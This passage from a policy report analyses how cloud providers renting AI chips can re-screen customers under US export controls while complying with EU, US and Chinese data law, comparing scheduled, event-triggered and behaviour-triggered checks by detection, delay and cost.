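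To pass the file on to BIS, the provider needs a legal basis and a ground for the transfer. A foreign authority's request is not in itself either one under *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, as the National Law Review's *EDPB Finalizes Guidelines on Data Transfers to Third Country Authorities* (2025) explains. The provider has to find both elsewhere in the GDPR or rely on an international agreement. It can avoid much of the difficulty by sending company facts. BIS needs to know above all where Lindgrund's ultimate parent has its headquarters, which is not personal data.

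The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers companies that offer the public computer storage or processing, which appears to include chip rental. These companies may not knowingly give customer records to a US government body unless an exception applies, such as the customer's consent, an emergency that threatens someone's life, or a valid legal demand. A subpoena is enough to obtain Lindgrund's name and address, payment details, session times and network addresses. Investigators normally need a court order for more detailed usage records and generally need a warrant for the customer's files.

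If the provider noticed that Lindgrund's use had jumped, it couldn't simply email the usage records to BIS. BIS could subpoena the basic details. A rule requiring routine reports would have to fit an exception in the American statute, most easily through a consent clause in the customer's contract. Lindgrund's consent would satisfy that statute, but it wouldn't count as the 12 administrators' consent under the GDPR.

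Storing a customer's file in Frankfurt would not keep it from US authorities, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 requires US providers to produce data they control wherever they store it. In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) recalled the backlash this law caused in France and expected foreign governments to see the US customer-identification rules the same way.

Lindgrund's total chip hours are not personal data, but the EU Data Act still protects them. Since September 2025, cloud providers have had to take measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU where access would conflict with EU or national law, for example on trade secrets. Without an international agreement, a provider may comply with a foreign order only if the foreign legal system requires such orders to be reasoned, proportionate and specific, and lets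 a court hear objections and weigh EU interests. The provider must then hand over as little data as possible and usually warn the customer first. An order about one suspected evader could meet these conditions, but a standing demand for every European customer's monthly usage figures probably couldn't.

The Suzhou fund adds a third legal system, China's. Under US rules, the provider should look for Chinese ownership of any size, so the provider asks who is behind the fund's 10 percent. China's Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law, both from 2021, prohibit people and organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. The fund may be free to answer a private provider, which is not such a body, though China's ordinary rules on sending personal data abroad still apply. The fund has a much stronger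 reason to refuse if it knows that its answer will go into a BIS file.

The provider therefore can't treat a lack of response from Suzhou as proof of concealment. It could check public Chinese company records or ask Lindgrund for the investment agreement it keeps in Germany. If neither shows who controls the fund, the provider can still conclude from the German register that the founders hold 90 percent of Lindgrund.

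### The EU's proposed changes

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, included two changes to the GDPR that would have made re-verification easier. The first would have narrowed the definition of personal data, which could have left more coded records outside the law. The second would have turned Article 22, which covers automated decisions, from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions, according to the digital-rights network EDRi (2026). A company could then have called an automated decision necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

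The EDPB and EDPS, the EU's two main data-protection bodies, strongly urged lawmakers to reject the new definition (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They also wanted to keep Article 22 as a prohibition, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. An early draft from the member states appeared to drop both proposed changes, which EDRi welcomed in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

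The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they would keep the existing definition. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the overall position and that the European Parliament expects to agree its own in February 2027. Negotiations on the final law can start only after that, so the provider has to check Lindgrund under the existing rules.

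The limits on face checks are the most likely to be relaxed. According to White, biometric verification is among the uses of sensitive data that the member states would allow with safeguards. The Council of the EU's May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), distinguishes comparing one face with one passport from searching a whole database for a match. It would allow the first where necessary, but companies would be expected to prefer less intrusive methods that are equally effective.

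### Is account-level data enough?

Privacy critics worry more about how the records could later be used than about any single check. A log that shows whether an owner has changed also shows when each administrator works, travels and falls ill. Once the provider has it, a government can demand it, a thief can steal it, and a manager can find new uses for it. Allison and Triolo cite French AI experts who warned President Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets and could strengthen US dominance in AI. Lindgrund employees who have never heard of export controls bear some of this risk without benefiting.

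Supporters of monitoring reply that providers don't need to read anyone's files, because account-level metadata, such as the number of chips, the hours and the power they draw, is enough to find large or unusual users. This is a good answer for consumption reviews, since the provider can calculate Lindgrund's TPP or spot a sixteenfold order without knowing any administrator's name.

Monitoring only aggregate data works less well for detecting ownership changes and stolen accounts, because those checks require company records and individual login data. Metadata is not exempt from the GDPR as a category, since login times are metadata and still personal data. Even totals can reveal business secrets. If Lindgrund's use falls sharply in May and its internet traffic rises, a competitor could guess that it has finished training and is about to launch.

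Supporters of continued monitoring are right that much of it can be done without data about individuals, but this doesn't justify the parts that use such data.

### Designs that fit the law

Re-screening triggered by events that concern the company is the easiest design to justify, and continuous news searches on every founder are the hardest. A new entry in the commercial register, a larger order or a change to a sanctions list gives the provider a specific reason to re-screen the customer, and the provider can start with public or company data.

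A scheduled refresh is also fairly easy to defend, because the GDPR requires controllers to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The provider should base the interval on risk and reuse data it already holds. A yearly check of the register suits an 800-chip customer, but even keeping a passport copy would be hard to defend for someone who rents one chip for an afternoon.

Behaviour-triggered review can start fairly easily from account totals. The provider should look at individual logins only when those totals, a customer complaint or a security alert gives it a reason. Alternatively, it should let software run the country check and show staff only the mismatches. Before starting, it should write a data-protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for high-risk monitoring. It should also name the few employees who may open the logs, record each time they do,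 and give people a way to correct mistakes. A person should decide on any suspension that is based on facts about an individual.

None of these safeguards gives the provider an EU legal obligation to rely on. Allison and Triolo suggest an international arrangement in which AI developers report large training runs to their own governments, which then share selected information with each other. Under a similar arrangement for chip rental, Lindgrund would identify its owners to a German authority, and the US provider would only confirm that Lindgrund had done so. The founders' passports would stay in Germany, and German or EU law would supply the legal basis. But the United States would have to trust Germany to find a hidden Chinese parent company, and Germany would have to agree to help enforce an American rule.

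## What each design would catch, and what it would cost

Data-protection law allows all three designs, so a provider can choose between them by what they catch, how quickly they catch it, and what they cost. No published trial seems to have tested them on the same customers, so the cases described so far are the best substitute.

### The evasions compared

The table assumes a yearly refresh and a provider that acts on what it finds, which Santander's staff often failed to do.

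| Evasion | Scheduled refresh | Event-triggered re-screening | Behaviour-triggered review |
|---|---|---|---|
| False identity at the start | Probably not. Ho's stolen details would have passed again unless the provider phoned Riot Games. | Possibly. No register entry changed, but Ho's requests for higher limits gave AWS a reason to check. | Probably, if the use contradicts the story, as with Santander's "translation" company. A patient impostor who pays could escape. |
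| Ownership change | Probably, but six months late on average, and only if the evidence shows the new parent. | Probably within weeks, if a register or the customer reports the sale. A sale higher up the chain could go unseen. | Probably not. Logins from Shenzhen would raise the question but not answer it. |
| Resale | No. Yunda, Indosat and Datasection's intermediary would have passed again. | Only if the contract requires notice of each new user. | Possibly. Datasection's order was too big for a marketing company, but Indosat's was plausible. |
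| Takeover | No. Digital River was still a genuine company. | Partly. A fresh login before a large order stops many thieves, but Storm-2139 used stolen keys and didn't need to place one. | Probably, from new devices, places or spending. A former employee may look familiar. |
| Sudden growth | Late. Tarnholt's 1,024 chips would run for six months on average. | Yes, before delivery, because the provider has to approve the order. | Yes, but only once the chips are running. |
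| Splitting between providers | No. Each provider sees an ordinary customer. | No, unless providers compare lists that name the same ultimate parent. | Partly. A limit on the rate of computing catches one huge cluster that moves around, but can miss several smaller ones running at once. |

These verdicts are probably too generous, because picking the right check is easier when the evasion is already known. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* is also cautious, rating thorough KYC checks and audits of customers' compute as "medium", meaning that a sophisticated customer could get round them. It rates comparing a customer's stated use with its line of business as "low". These ratings are based on the authors' judgement rather than on tests.

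According to the same paper, KYC checks work before an export but can't serve as ongoing monitoring. That is more of a problem for a chip seller, whose dealings with the customer may end at delivery, than for a cloud provider, which can repeat the check while the customer is still using its service.

The signals in the behaviour column may become less useful over time. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) suggests that someone misusing a finished model may not need enough computing power to stand out to a cloud provider. Heavy use also becomes a poorer warning sign as more customers run models on a large scale for honest purposes.

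### How long a change goes unseen

If reviews happen at a fixed interval T, a change that occurs at a random time goes unnoticed for T/2 on average, which is six months for yearly reviews.

This assumes that every review finds the change. If each yearly review independently has a 50% chance of finding it, the average rises to 18 months.

A short project can be over before the review. A two-month training run that starts at random escapes a yearly review with a probability of

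1 − 2/12 ≈ 83%

When the review falls during the run, the run is half finished on average. A yearly review therefore prevents only about 8 percent of the computing in such runs, even if the provider cuts the customer off immediately.

Now suppose the provider adds a trigger, which notices the change with probability p after a delay d. If the trigger fails, the scheduled review is still there. As long as d is short compared with T, the average exposure is roughly

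p·d + (1 − p)·T/2

For an ownership change, assume that the trigger notices 80 percent of sales after 14 days, and that the provider also reviews every customer once a year:

0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 182.5 = 47.7 days

Tarnholt could perform about 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations on 1,024 chips in that time. Under the yearly review alone, the average would be 6.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. For the two-month run, the chance of escaping altogether falls from 83 to 17 percent, and the provider prevents about 63 percent of its computing.

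About three-quarters of the 47.7 days comes from sales that the trigger misses. Cutting the trigger's delay from 14 days to one would save only 10 days on average, while raising its success rate from 80 to 90 percent would save 17, and reviewing customers every six months would save 18. A provider that has bought a fast data feed therefore still has good reason to keep its scheduled reviews.

### Nine true alerts and two hundred false ones

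Suppose 10 of a provider's 10,000 customers are diverting compute to restricted users, and a behaviour test catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 2 percent of the other customers.

| | Diverting | Honest | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 9 | 200 | 209 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 9,790 | 9,791 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only about 4 percent of the alerts are correct, which is far too few to justify suspending a customer over an alert. But a flagged customer is 43 times as likely to be diverting compute as one picked at random, so an alert does justify asking the customer about it.

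All three inputs are assumptions. Nobody has published the share of cloud customers that divert compute. Rahman and Tajdari's tests showed that the 90 percent figure is optimistic for customers who disguise their work. Their classifier was also designed to detect AI training, which most of these customers are allowed to do.

### Staff hours and money

The median US compliance officer earned $38.81 an hour in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) puts wages at 70 percent of private employers' labour costs. If compliance officers receive average benefits, an hour of their time costs about $55.

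Automated identity checks are much cheaper. The payments company Stripe charges €1.25 to compare an identity document with a selfie, according to Stripe's *The easiest way to verify identities*. Trust Swiftly, which sells a competing service, lists Stripe's US price as $1.50. Another vendor, Didit, charges from $2.00 to verify a company, and $0.07 a year to keep checking a name it has already screened. The average digital identity check cost about $0.20 in 2025, according to a Juniper Research figure in ComplyCube's *A Complete Guide to ID Verification Pricing and Pricing Models*.

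These products confirm that a company or a passport is real. At that price, they are unlikely to trace a Luxembourg holding company to an owner in Shenzhen, so the calculation includes the cost of an ownership database and an analyst. It compares two invented companies, a large cloud provider with 10,000 business customers renting AI chips and a small rental firm with 200.

| Item | Figure used | Basis |
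|---|---|---|
| Analyst | $55 an hour | Official wage and benefit figures |
| Automated check of one company and two owners | $5 | List prices |
| Watching three names for a year | $0.21 | List price |
| Scheduled review | 1 hour per customer per year | Assumption |
| Changes that need an analyst | 5% of customers a year, 2 hours each | Assumption |
| Ownership database | $100,000 a year (large company), $15,000 (small firm) | Assumption |
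| Behaviour alert | 3 hours each | Assumption |
| Monitoring software and its upkeep | $400,000 a year (large company), $40,000 (small firm) | Assumption |

| Design, applied to every customer | Large company | Small firm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Yearly refresh | 10,000 hours, $600,000 | 200 hours, $12,000 |
| Event-triggered re-screening | 1,000 hours, $157,000 | 20 hours, $16,000 |
| Behaviour-triggered review | 627 hours, $434,000 | 13 hours, $41,000 |

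The large company would need five or six full-time analysts for the yearly refresh. Event-triggered re-screening would cost it about a quarter as much, because analysts open only the files that have changed. The small firm would pay more for event-triggered re-screening than for the yearly refresh. Event-triggered re-screening costs it about $81 per customer, compared with $16 for the large company, because the cost of the database is spread over so few customers.

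Minimum charges can also raise the price per check for small firms. Trust Swiftly lists a plan from the identity company Persona at $250 a month, including 500 checks. A firm that checks two people at each of its 200 customers once a year would pay $7.50 per check on that plan, compared with $1.50 at Stripe, which charges for each check.

Still, these costs are small relative to revenue. If the small firm rents out 3,000 H100s around the clock at the October 2026 price, it takes in about $72 million a year, and running all three designs would cost roughly 0.1 percent of that.

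### When the provider suspends the wrong customer

On 19 May 2026 Google Cloud suspended the account of Railway, a company that runs other companies' software. Railway has over three million users with around 10 million services, according to TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'*. A headline in The Stack put Railway's spending with Google at $2 million a month, about the same as Tarnholt's bill.

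Google restored access within seven minutes of Railway's emergency request, according to webhosting.today (2026), but Railway was offline for about eight hours. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) explain in *Railway GCP Account Suspension Incident Report* that the failure spread to work running outside Google's cloud because Railway's network depended on the suspended account. One Railway customer made an emergency move to Microsoft's Azure, according to InfoQ (2026).

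Railway reported that an automated action had wrongly flagged its account and many others. Google had not publicly explained why, so the case may have had nothing to do with identity checks. It is still good evidence of the harm a wrong suspension can do, and it shows that even customers who spend heavily can be wrongly suspended.

If the large company suspended all 200 falsely flagged customers for eight hours each, and each rented 64 H100s on average, the lost computing would be worth about $281,000, eight times what the analysts cost. The loss would rise to $736,000 if the customers rented Nvidia's newer B300s, which went for $7.19 an hour in late November, according to *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). Neither figure includes losses from unsaved work or from outages in the customers' own services.

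Losing customers would cost the provider more than the reviews. A customer with 64 H100s pays about $1.5 million a year. If the provider keeps 20 percent of that as profit, losing two such customers would cost it about $600,000 a year, which is more than it would spend on a yearly review of all 10,000 customers.

The provider can avoid most of this by capping the account and asking first. This gives a real diverter a few more days of computing, which is acceptable when 96 percent of alerts are false. But if the account looks stolen, the provider should stop the thief's machines at once.

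### Customers who go elsewhere

Critics argue that strict checks move demand without reducing it. Gear Live cites Charles Mok's warning in *The Diplomat* that broad restrictions could push legitimate customers in third countries towards Chinese clouds, which are courting them. A customer that finds a US provider's checks too slow or intrusive could go to Huawei Cloud or Alibaba Cloud.

The objection is strong for those honest customers but weaker for restricted users. If a restricted user ends up on Huawei's chips, US export controls have still kept it off Nvidia's. The controls fail if it rents the same Nvidia chips from a provider that does not check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that a customer refused by one provider can spread its work across several others or move to another jurisdiction.

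Suppose the large company catches nine diverters and closes their accounts, and six of them rent the same chips elsewhere. The company's records show nine successes, but only three customers have lost access. A regulator would have to collect the names of closed accounts from many providers to see that the other six still had access.

Moving to an unchecked provider is attractive because buying a server illegally is so expensive. Stan reports that a B300 server costs up to $3.4 million on Shenzhen's grey market. If the server holds the usual eight chips, $3.4 million would rent eight B300s for almost seven years at the November price. A dishonest provider could therefore charge well above that price and still attract customers.

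Providers with empty data centres will find such customers harder to refuse. The head of Liquid Compute, a start-up that tracks the market, told Bloomberg that Asian rental firms that had served Chinese companies now had spare capacity and were trying to sell it to US customers. Rents for B300 chips fell 7 percent in less than a month. Long contracts also make refusal harder. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Chinese customers had reserved much of the new capacity in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand for five to seven years, which was legal at the time.

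Some sellers of Nvidia chips have reportedly told rental firms that they will supply nothing if any of the capacity goes to Chinese companies (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). That is stricter than both the November 2026 rule and Nvidia's own previous limit of half a firm's chips. A small Chinese-owned hospital could therefore lose access that the rule allows.

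No check on cloud customers would catch people who buy the hardware outright. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that a vendor in Shenzhen said he also sold to Russians and Iranians.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* argues that a check can be useful even if it can be evaded, as long as it makes evasion more expensive. That is fair, but checks also cost the provider money, and it loses customers to less careful competitors. Rules that apply to every provider of the same chips would do more to solve this problem than a stricter programme at any one company.

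### Which assumptions matter most

| Result for the large company | Assumption | If it changes |
|---|---|---|
| A yearly refresh costs $600,000 | Each review takes an analyst one hour | $233,000 at 20 minutes, $1.7 million at three hours |
| An ownership change goes unseen for 48 days | The trigger notices 80% of sales | 115 days at 40% |
| The behaviour test catches 9 of 10 diverters | They do not disguise their work well | 5 of 10 if the test catches half |
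| It raises 200 false alarms a year | Each customer gets one result a year | About 2,400 if the test runs monthly and its errors are independent |
| About 4% of alerts are true | One customer in 1,000 diverts compute | 31% if it is one in 100, 0.4% if it is one in 10,000 |
| Wrong suspensions cost $281,000 | The provider suspends first, for eight hours | $1.7 million for two days, close to nothing if it asks first |

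Even if identity checks were free, the yearly refresh would cost only 8 percent less. The number of false alarms could change far more, because behaviour software runs all year. In practice, the errors would not be independent, since the same unusual but honest customers would keep setting off the test. A provider could record their explanations to avoid asking them every month.

### Matching the checks to the customer

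A provider can check customers differently and refresh some facts more often than others. *Provable Compliance* (2026) proposes a system that repeats a check when a fact has become too old for the decision at hand, or when an event casts doubt on it. A compute provider using this system would search sanctions lists whenever they change and ask about purpose when a customer wants more chips. Scheduled reviews would remain one of several triggers for repeating a check.

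The large company could divide its customers by size. The numbers in each group are assumptions.

| Customer's H100s, or equivalent | Customers | Checks | Analyst hours a year |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Under 16 | 8,000 | Spending cap, automatic name searches and a yearly automated company check. An analyst looks only if something has changed (2% a year). | 160 |
| 16 to 255 | 1,800 | The same automatic checks, a one-hour yearly review, ownership triggers and behaviour monitoring. Large orders need a fresh login and approval. | 1,980 |
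| 256 or more | 200 | All of these, but with a four-hour review every six months that covers owners, funding and the list of end users. | 1,620 |

The upper boundary is 256 chips because three customers of that size can together put a provider over the November rule's limit. If all ten diverters are in the two larger groups, behaviour alerts from those groups would add about 150 hours. The total is about 3,900 hours and $737,000 a year, compared with 11,600 hours and $1.19 million for applying all three designs to everyone. For the largest customers, the average exposure after a sale falls from 48 days to 29.

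Riskier customers should also get the closer review, whatever their size. Examples are a reseller with 40 chips, a company whose owners the provider can't trace, and a small Chinese-owned customer if the provider is already near the limit.

The small firm could use the same three groups without buying the database or the software, relying instead on free registers, its billing records and a contract that requires customers to report a sale. If its customers were divided in the same proportions, this would take about 80 hours and cost less than $5,000 a year. The firm would miss more sales, but even if it learned of only 40 percent of them within two weeks, the six-monthly review would keep the average exposure for its largest customers to about 60 days.

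Any threshold gives customers a reason to stay just below it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends revising such thresholds periodically, or tying them to a figure such as the world's yearly compute output, so that they don't catch more and more ordinary customers. A provider could also add up the chips of all accounts with the same parent, and give a full review to a random 1 percent of its smallest customers. That would take the large company another 80 hours, or $4,400. It would rarely find a diverter, but customers could rely less on small orders to avoid scrutiny.
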